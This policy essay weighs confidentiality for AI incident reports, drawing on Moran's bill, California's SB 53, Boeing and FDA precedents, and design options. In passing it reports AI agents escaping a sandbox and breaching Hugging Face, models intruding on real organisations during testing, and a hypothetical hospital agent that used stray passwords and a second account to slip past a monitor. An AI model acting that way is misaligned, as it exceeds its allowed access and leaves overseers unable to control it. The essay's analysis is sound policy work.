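Moran's bill would instead put both kinds of event into one compulsory system and protect everything in it. A separate system for near misses could protect reports strongly, since nobody has been hurt and nobody needs the report for a lawsuit. Near misses are also much more common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm, while 82% caused none.

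Their case studies are better evidence about design than about the effects of protection. They chose industries with well-established reporting systems and did not try to measure how those systems would have performed under other legal rules. They also left the costs and benefits of AI incident reporting for others to calculate.

### What AI developers have disclosed so far

There is no public figure for how many incident reports California has received. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked about this at a hearing on 10 August, according to the CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Jonathan Snow of the state's emergency office gave no number but said the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their incidents.

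Bauer-Kahan also said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The state's first summary, due in January, may show how many reports it received. If it shows none, outsiders won't know whether developers withheld information or had nothing that met the narrow definition.

AI companies have disclosed several incidents without special protection. Snow told the hearing that the accounts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were voluntary. These companies took a legal risk, and California sued OpenAI within four months of its announcement. Their disclosures are evidence against the strongest version of the argument for protection, that companies will never reveal a serious failure if others can use it against them.

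But the chance of detection was already high, which left OpenAI little room to stay silent. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI acknowledged its part, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face and law enforcement might well have traced the attack to OpenAI anyway.

Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of candour, because the company searched for incidents itself. Fox Business' *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing* reports that, after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three intrusions by its models. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the California hearing that OpenAI's publication had made this search possible.

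If OpenAI had told only a government agency, in confidence, Anthropic would not have known to check its logs unless officials had warned it. Moran's bill would allow such a warning, but Anthropic would have had to wait for it. Public disclosure can also lead to more reports, so an estimate of how many reports protection adds should subtract those that secrecy prevents.

Companies have been less open about what they knew beforehand. OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face breach. Their investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, though OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local. The researchers also agreed not to assess how well the company had responded. Reuters, not OpenAI, told the public about the agents' activity on the German website DseWiki.

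Members of Congress had a similar problem with Anthropic, whose first reply did not address a question they had asked. In a follow-up letter published by Rep. Casar's office, they asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, a security firm involved in the tests, had noticed unusual activity before 23 July. They also asked whether anyone had collected network logs and been responsible for reviewing them.

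These gaps fit the argument for protection better than the number of disclosures does. The companies described what their models had done and how they were fixing the problem, but gave much less detail about earlier warnings. Hoefer points out that information about what engineers knew, and when, is valuable both for preventing the next incident and for proving a case against the company. Companies might disclose more of it in a confidential report with an evidentiary bar. But they also worry about their reputations, which the bar would not protect.

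Other developers' silence is harder to interpret. When KQED reported on the breach in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that their models had escaped containment. Google DeepMind, xAI and others may have had no such incidents, may not have looked for any, or may have found some and not disclosed them.

A company that discloses alone also suffers while competitors that disclose less look safer. This may be one reason OpenAI asked California in August to add rules to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Kolt and colleagues had predicted that developers would hesitate to report without assurance that their competitors would too. A reporting duty that applies to every developer solves that problem even if it doesn't protect the information they report.

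In March 2025, Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The agreement provides some protection by letting recipients use the information only for listed safety and security purposes. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) reports that the first year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements at member companies. It also warns that sharing becomes less valuable if companies fear penalties or lawsuits.

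The forum has an interest in that conclusion, and its brief doesn't give the number or content of the exchanges, so outsiders can't check how frank they were. The members' agreement also doesn't bind courts.

California may soon provide more evidence. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations include wider incident reporting and independent testing throughout a model's development, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

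If the legislature adopts both, testers could compare a sample of a developer's logs with the incidents it had reported. Aviation researchers have made similar comparisons for bird strikes on airliners, and one study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that 91% of these strikes reached the FAA's records. Measuring the share of AI incidents reported before and after a change in legal protection would give much better evidence than counting reports. To see whether protection had made developers franker, testers could also check whether the reports mentioned earlier warnings that appear in the logs.

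## Whether protection shields developers from accountability

If protection works as its supporters hope, the developer tells officials everything about the hospital shutdown, including what its team had known since December. Patients and hospitals then depend on those officials to read the report carefully and act on it. Critics of secrecy object that nobody outside government could tell whether the officials had done so.

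### Checking the regulator

The critics' best example is Boeing's 737 MAX. Boeing told the FAA that its MCAS flight-control software could activate only in one unusual manoeuvre. A Boeing employee later realised that it could also activate at ordinary flying speeds, but the company did not correct what it had told the agency, and pilots' manuals did not mention the software. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA found that most of the contributing causes involved MCAS.

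The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, reviewed Boeing's repairs and let the plane fly again in November 2020. Flyers Rights, a passengers' group, requested the documents behind that decision. The FAA found more than 100 and withheld or redacted most of them under FOIA's Exemption 4. The group pointed out that the head of the FAA had promised Congress transparency and Boeing's chief executive had promised "the most open book the world has ever seen". The D.C. Circuit held in *Flyers Rights Education Fund v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2023) that such general promises did not commit the agency to releasing particular documents.

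The court also let the FAA withhold its own staff's comments, two documents entirely and two in part, because they would have revealed Boeing's technical information. An AI regulator could use the same argument. If Commerce Department engineers commented on the developer's safeguards appendix, their comments would show whether anyone had asked why the monitor checked each account separately. But the department might be able to withhold them because they would also describe the monitor.

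Varadarajan's *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* (2024) cites the Boeing documents as an example of company information that could show the public whether an agency is doing its job. Fierce Sensors' *How Boeing secrets in two deadly 737 MAX crashes are shielding FAA* reports that some critics said the secrecy was protecting the FAA's "incompetence".

Defenders of confidentiality can reply that Boeing still faced scrutiny. The FAA published a summary of its review and released some material over Boeing's objections. House committee staff investigated the plane's original approval and published a long report. Boeing also admitted the deception in a $2.5 billion agreement with the Justice Department.

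But those investigations mostly explained how the first approval went wrong. The withheld documents concerned the second approval, and six aviation safety experts supported the request for them in court. Without the documents, outsiders had to trust the agency that Boeing had already misled once. Confidentiality is easier to defend when a second independent body can also read the documents.

California has no such body for AI incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a system in which companies disclose evidence about their risk management and government bodies verify it. The legislature weakened the verification. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), amendments meant to satisfy opponents removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The bill would also have made public developers' assessments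 of the risk from internal use of their models, but the amendments replaced these with confidential summaries for the state. The emergency office must review the incident reports it receives, but the law does not empower it to inspect a developer's logs.

### Hazards that stay hidden from users

A regulator can also have information about a dangerous product that the people using it lack. Douglas Kwazneski, an American surgeon, was helping to remove an appendix when the surgical stapler locked. He searched the FDA's public database of medical device failures and found nothing about the problem. He surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds of them had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

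Under a programme that began in 1997, the FDA let some device manufacturers report well-known problems in periodic spreadsheets, which the public could not see, instead of filing each one in the public database. KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* revealed that in 2016 the public database received 84 reports of surgical stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the hidden one received nearly 10,000. A former head of the FDA had never heard of the programme.

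The secrecy also distorted competition. Medtronic, the market leader in staplers, used the exemption, while Ethicon, its main rival, said it had not. A hospital that compared the two companies' public records could have wrongly concluded that Medtronic's products failed less often. A consultant to manufacturers told KFF Health News that sales staff could try to win over a doctor by printing out only the public reports.

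The FDA had a sensible reason for starting the programme. About 15 staff were reviewing thousands of reports a month, many of them nearly identical, and spreadsheets let them look for new problems or sudden increases. Shuren, who led the FDA device centre that had granted 108 exemptions, defended the programme on those grounds when he announced its end in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*. He also noted that product labels often already described the risks.

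Researchers asked the FDA to release the hidden reports. Its commissioner at first had no immediate plans to do so, according to KFF Health News' *Device-Safety Experts To FDA*. In June 2019 the agency ended the programme and published the data, which covered 5.7 million incidents. KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* counted 176 deaths among them. The rules allowed companies to report about two-thirds of those deaths this way, but not the other 59, and only eight of those 59 appeared to have been corrected. This suggests the FDA was not checking the spreadsheets as closely as its defence implied.

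The FDA began a review of stapler safety soon after the first article and tightened its regulation of staplers in 2021. It had held most of the relevant reports for years, so publicity probably helped prompt these steps. The old reports are public but hard to find, because they are still missing from the main public database. The FDA offers them as separate files on its *MDR Data Files* page.

This history is strong evidence about secrecy but only weak evidence about candour, because manufacturers had to report in either format. It doesn't show whether they would have written less if they had expected the public to read their reports.

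AI incident reports could leave hospitals in the same position as those surgeons. After the Chicago shutdown, other hospitals would want to know whether their own agent could create a second account. State officials could warn them, and Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would let the Commerce Department do so, but neither the state laws nor the bill requires a warning. The states' yearly summaries would come out many months later and would not name the product. A developer that kept quiet could keep selling the agent to hospitals that had no reason to ask about the problem.

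### What an injured person could still find

Under the independent-source rule in Moran's bill, the patient could probably prove the shutdown itself without the federal report. The rule helps much less when the victim doesn't know that AI was involved. Suppose the agent had instead changed one dose in a medication order and left the server running. The patient would see what looked like a nurse's mistake. The developer might discover from its logs that the agent changed the dose and tell the Commerce Department, but nobody would have to tell the patient, who could settle with the hospital and never think to ask for the logs.

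The logs must also still exist. American courts generally expect a company to keep relevant records once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. That duty covers the developer's logs from February, since a patient had been badly hurt by then, but perhaps not its test records from December, which predate the injury. If the developer routinely deletes test logs after 30 days, it could have lawfully erased them before the shutdown. An injured person in California or Illinois generally has two years to sue. By then, the only written record of what the team knew might be the early draft, which Moran's bill could keep out of court.

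A judge can punish a company for losing evidence, but the rules are lenient. In federal court, the judge may tell the jury to assume that missing electronic data was unfavourable to the company only if the company destroyed it to keep it from the other side. Judges can also order a developer to stop deleting data. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and others, a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have erased. But the order came well over a year after the newspaper sued, and it could not restore logs that had already been deleted.

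Moran's bill, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, does not require developers to preserve logs, although CIRCIA, the 2022 cyber-reporting law it resembles, requires companies to preserve data about incidents they report. Without such a requirement, the evidence that the independent-source rule would let the patient use may no longer exist. The Secretary of Commerce could perhaps add one, since the bill allows any regulations needed to carry it out.

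### Reporting in order to block the use of evidence

A developer might file a report partly to make damaging material unusable. This tactic would rarely work under Moran's bill, because the bill's evidentiary bar does not cover records that already existed.

The restriction on regulators is easier to exploit. It covers all "information submitted under this section", even if the developer wrote it long before the incident and did not have to send it. A developer that expected an investigation could put its entire test history into a follow-up report. An agency that later brought a case would have to show that it had learned each fact some other way.

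A demand from the Commerce Department might also prevent other agencies from using a developer's records for enforcement. The bill lets the department compel a developer to produce records, including any it left out of its report. Those records would help officials check whether the report was complete, but the developer could argue that it had "submitted" them too and that they were therefore protected.

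Defenders of the bill could answer that this would be a foolish strategy, because the developer would be giving the government a detailed account of its own failures, which officials could use to prevent danger or penalise late reporting. The department must also define which categories of information developers have to report, and it could refuse to treat irrelevant attachments as submissions. No AI company has been able to try the tactic, because the bill is not law. But hospitals have claimed protection for reports that state rules already required, so legislators should expect companies to test how far the protection extends. Legislators could prevent much of the problem by protecting only the information that the rules require.

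### Who supports protection, and how much

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents several leading developers, wants to separate voluntary sharing from compulsory reporting. It would limit compulsory reports to precisely defined incidents and leave most near misses to voluntary channels. It argues that if sharing a warning could trigger a duty to report, "organizations will rationally limit what they share". This is plausible, but the arrangement would also let developers decide which near misses the government hears about.

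Other industry groups have focused on trade secrets. NetChoice, a technology trade association, said the audits and data-sharing rules in a bipartisan federal AI bill "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that opponents of SB 53 raised the same fear.

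Developers have also disagreed. Anthropic supported SB 53. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they signed Europe's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. In 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit when people can sue over disasters, such as those that kill or seriously injure 100 people. To qualify, a developer would have to publish safety and transparency reports and must not have acted intentionally or recklessly, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). Under SB 3444, developers would publish more and face less liability, whereas Moran's bill leaves liability in place but keeps the developer's report out of court.

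Many AI safety organisations accept confidentiality because they want the government to receive reports at all. Encode (2025), an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, joined other organisations in asking Newsom to sign it. According to StateScoop's *Advocacy groups urge Newsom to sign California's AI bill*, they wanted published safety plans, incident reports to the state and protection for whistleblowers. They backed the bill even though it kept the incident reports from the public.

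Two safety groups have endorsed Rep. Nathaniel Moran's bill. In his announcement, the head of the AI Policy Network said that government needs "a reliable window" into dangerous capabilities, and the head of the Alliance for Secure AI called for ways to identify risks early. Neither mentioned the evidentiary bar, so it is unclear whether the groups support it or accept it as a concession needed to get the reports.

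Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), another advocacy group, supports confidentiality for companies' information but not for the government's rules. In *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, Robusto (2025) made ARI's case for a voluntary reporting system with "strict cybersecurity and confidentiality guarantees". But when the White House refused to publish its framework for testing models, ARI's president, Brad Carson, objected that a rulebook restrains companies only "if people outside those companies know what the rules are" (Rocco, *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*). The two positions are consistent, since a company has a much stronger claim to secrecy for its detection methods than a government has for its standards.

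Consumer advocates and plaintiffs' lawyers are more suspicious. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told the *Washington Examiner* that the bipartisan bill would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce it. Sean Domnick of the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, wrote in a statement for a Senate forum on AI that "without public accountability, there is no safety". He was discussing AI in general, before Moran introduced his bill, but his view is hard to reconcile with an evidentiary bar. His members earn their living from lawsuits, which the developers who favour protection would rather avoid.

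Press-freedom groups do not appear to have taken a public position on the AI reporting laws. But press and open-government groups objected to the public-records exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, and Moran's exemption closely resembles that one.

### Designs that limit the cost

Legislators can keep some reported information confidential and still inform the public. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a national reporting hub that would keep sensitive details confidential but give the public less detailed data. This proposal and existing laws suggest several ways to combine confidentiality with public disclosure, each with drawbacks.

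| Design | Who proposes or uses it | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| No protection for late or false reports | The FAA's waiver for pilots excludes late reports | A company that has missed the deadline has less reason to come forward |
| Delayed publication | US securities rules on cyberattacks, where national security or public safety requires it | Users remain unaware during the delay |
| Public facts, confidential analysis | Croxton and colleagues; US crash data on driver-assistance systems | Outsiders can't fully judge why a safeguard failed |
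| Access for vetted researchers | The EU's Digital Services Act, for large online platforms | Secrets reach more people, and the public relies on a chosen few |
| Separate bodies for learning and enforcement | Croxton and colleagues; NASA's reporting system for pilots | Enforcers may never hear of a violation |
| Preservation duties | CIRCIA; GovAI | Storage costs, and more private data at risk |
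| Protected employee reports | SB 53; Robusto | Companies lose some control over their secrets |

Moran's bill does not remove protection from late or false reports. A developer that lied in its report could be fined under the bill but would keep the evidentiary bar against the patient. Congress could remove the bar for reports that a judge finds knowingly false, with little burden on honest companies. A rule for late reports is harder to write. The hospital developer arguably should have reported in December, so a strict deadline would remove protection from its admission that the team had known since then. A better rule might remove protection only if the developer deliberately delayed.

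A draft provision for a Defense Department reporting programme would protect a person who reports in good faith from losing a contract "on the basis of that report alone". The law firm Wiley points out in *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* that this may offer less security than contractors hope for. The department could still act on other evidence, so the public gives up little by offering this protection, but a nervous company might not find it very reassuring.

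Delay works best for information that attackers could use, such as the account-linking flaw. Croxton and colleagues would give organisations earlier or more complete access to the data if they contribute reports and let others see redacted, anonymous versions of them. That would give companies a reason to share, but hospitals and journalists would get later or less complete access.

Public summaries must be detailed enough to be useful. From 2017 the FDA required companies in its hidden programme to file a public companion report, which gave the number of incidents. The programme that replaced it also lets companies summarise malfunctions, but not deaths or serious injuries. Patient advocates complain that one entry in the database can represent 156 events. A summary of an AI incident would also need to name the product. That would expose the developer to bad publicity and perhaps lawsuits,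 but without the name a hospital can't tell whether the warning applies to its system.

Giving researchers access would not be enough by itself. S. Lori Brown, then an FDA official, used the hidden stapler reports for a study she published in a medical journal in 2004. She counted more than 5,100 malfunctions and injuries in the first 28 months and called the deaths in the public reports a "reason for concern". Her article was one of the few public documents to mention the programme, but Kwazneski still didn't know about it when he searched for stapler failures years later.

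Several proposals would give the job of learning from reports to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which doesn't punish companies. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a voluntary programme there to collect reports of AI flaws. Croxton and colleagues estimated that their hub would cost $10–25 million a year. They also suggested that its staff might share incidents with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, while taking steps to limit retribution against companies that had reported them voluntarily. Sharing reports with enforcers undermines the reason for separating learning from enforcement, so a developer's lawyer would want to know what those steps were.

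Others in the supply chain could report too. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that New York's RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and that those who deploy AI should also report. They recommend making reports cheaper to file and setting strict standards for conflicts of interest. If the hospital and the maintenance firm also had to report, officials could compare three accounts of the shutdown, and the developer would find it harder to leave out an awkward fact.

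Employees may know things that no other source does. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) called whistleblower protection one of the main ways to make AI development more transparent. SB 53 protects some employees who go to the authorities. It also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to employees who use it.

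But the protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and the legislature removed contractors from it. The employee must also reasonably believe that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The engineer who saw the agent using stray passwords in December would probably not have met that standard. California's general whistleblower law might have helped, but only if the engineer reasonably believed that somebody had broken the law.
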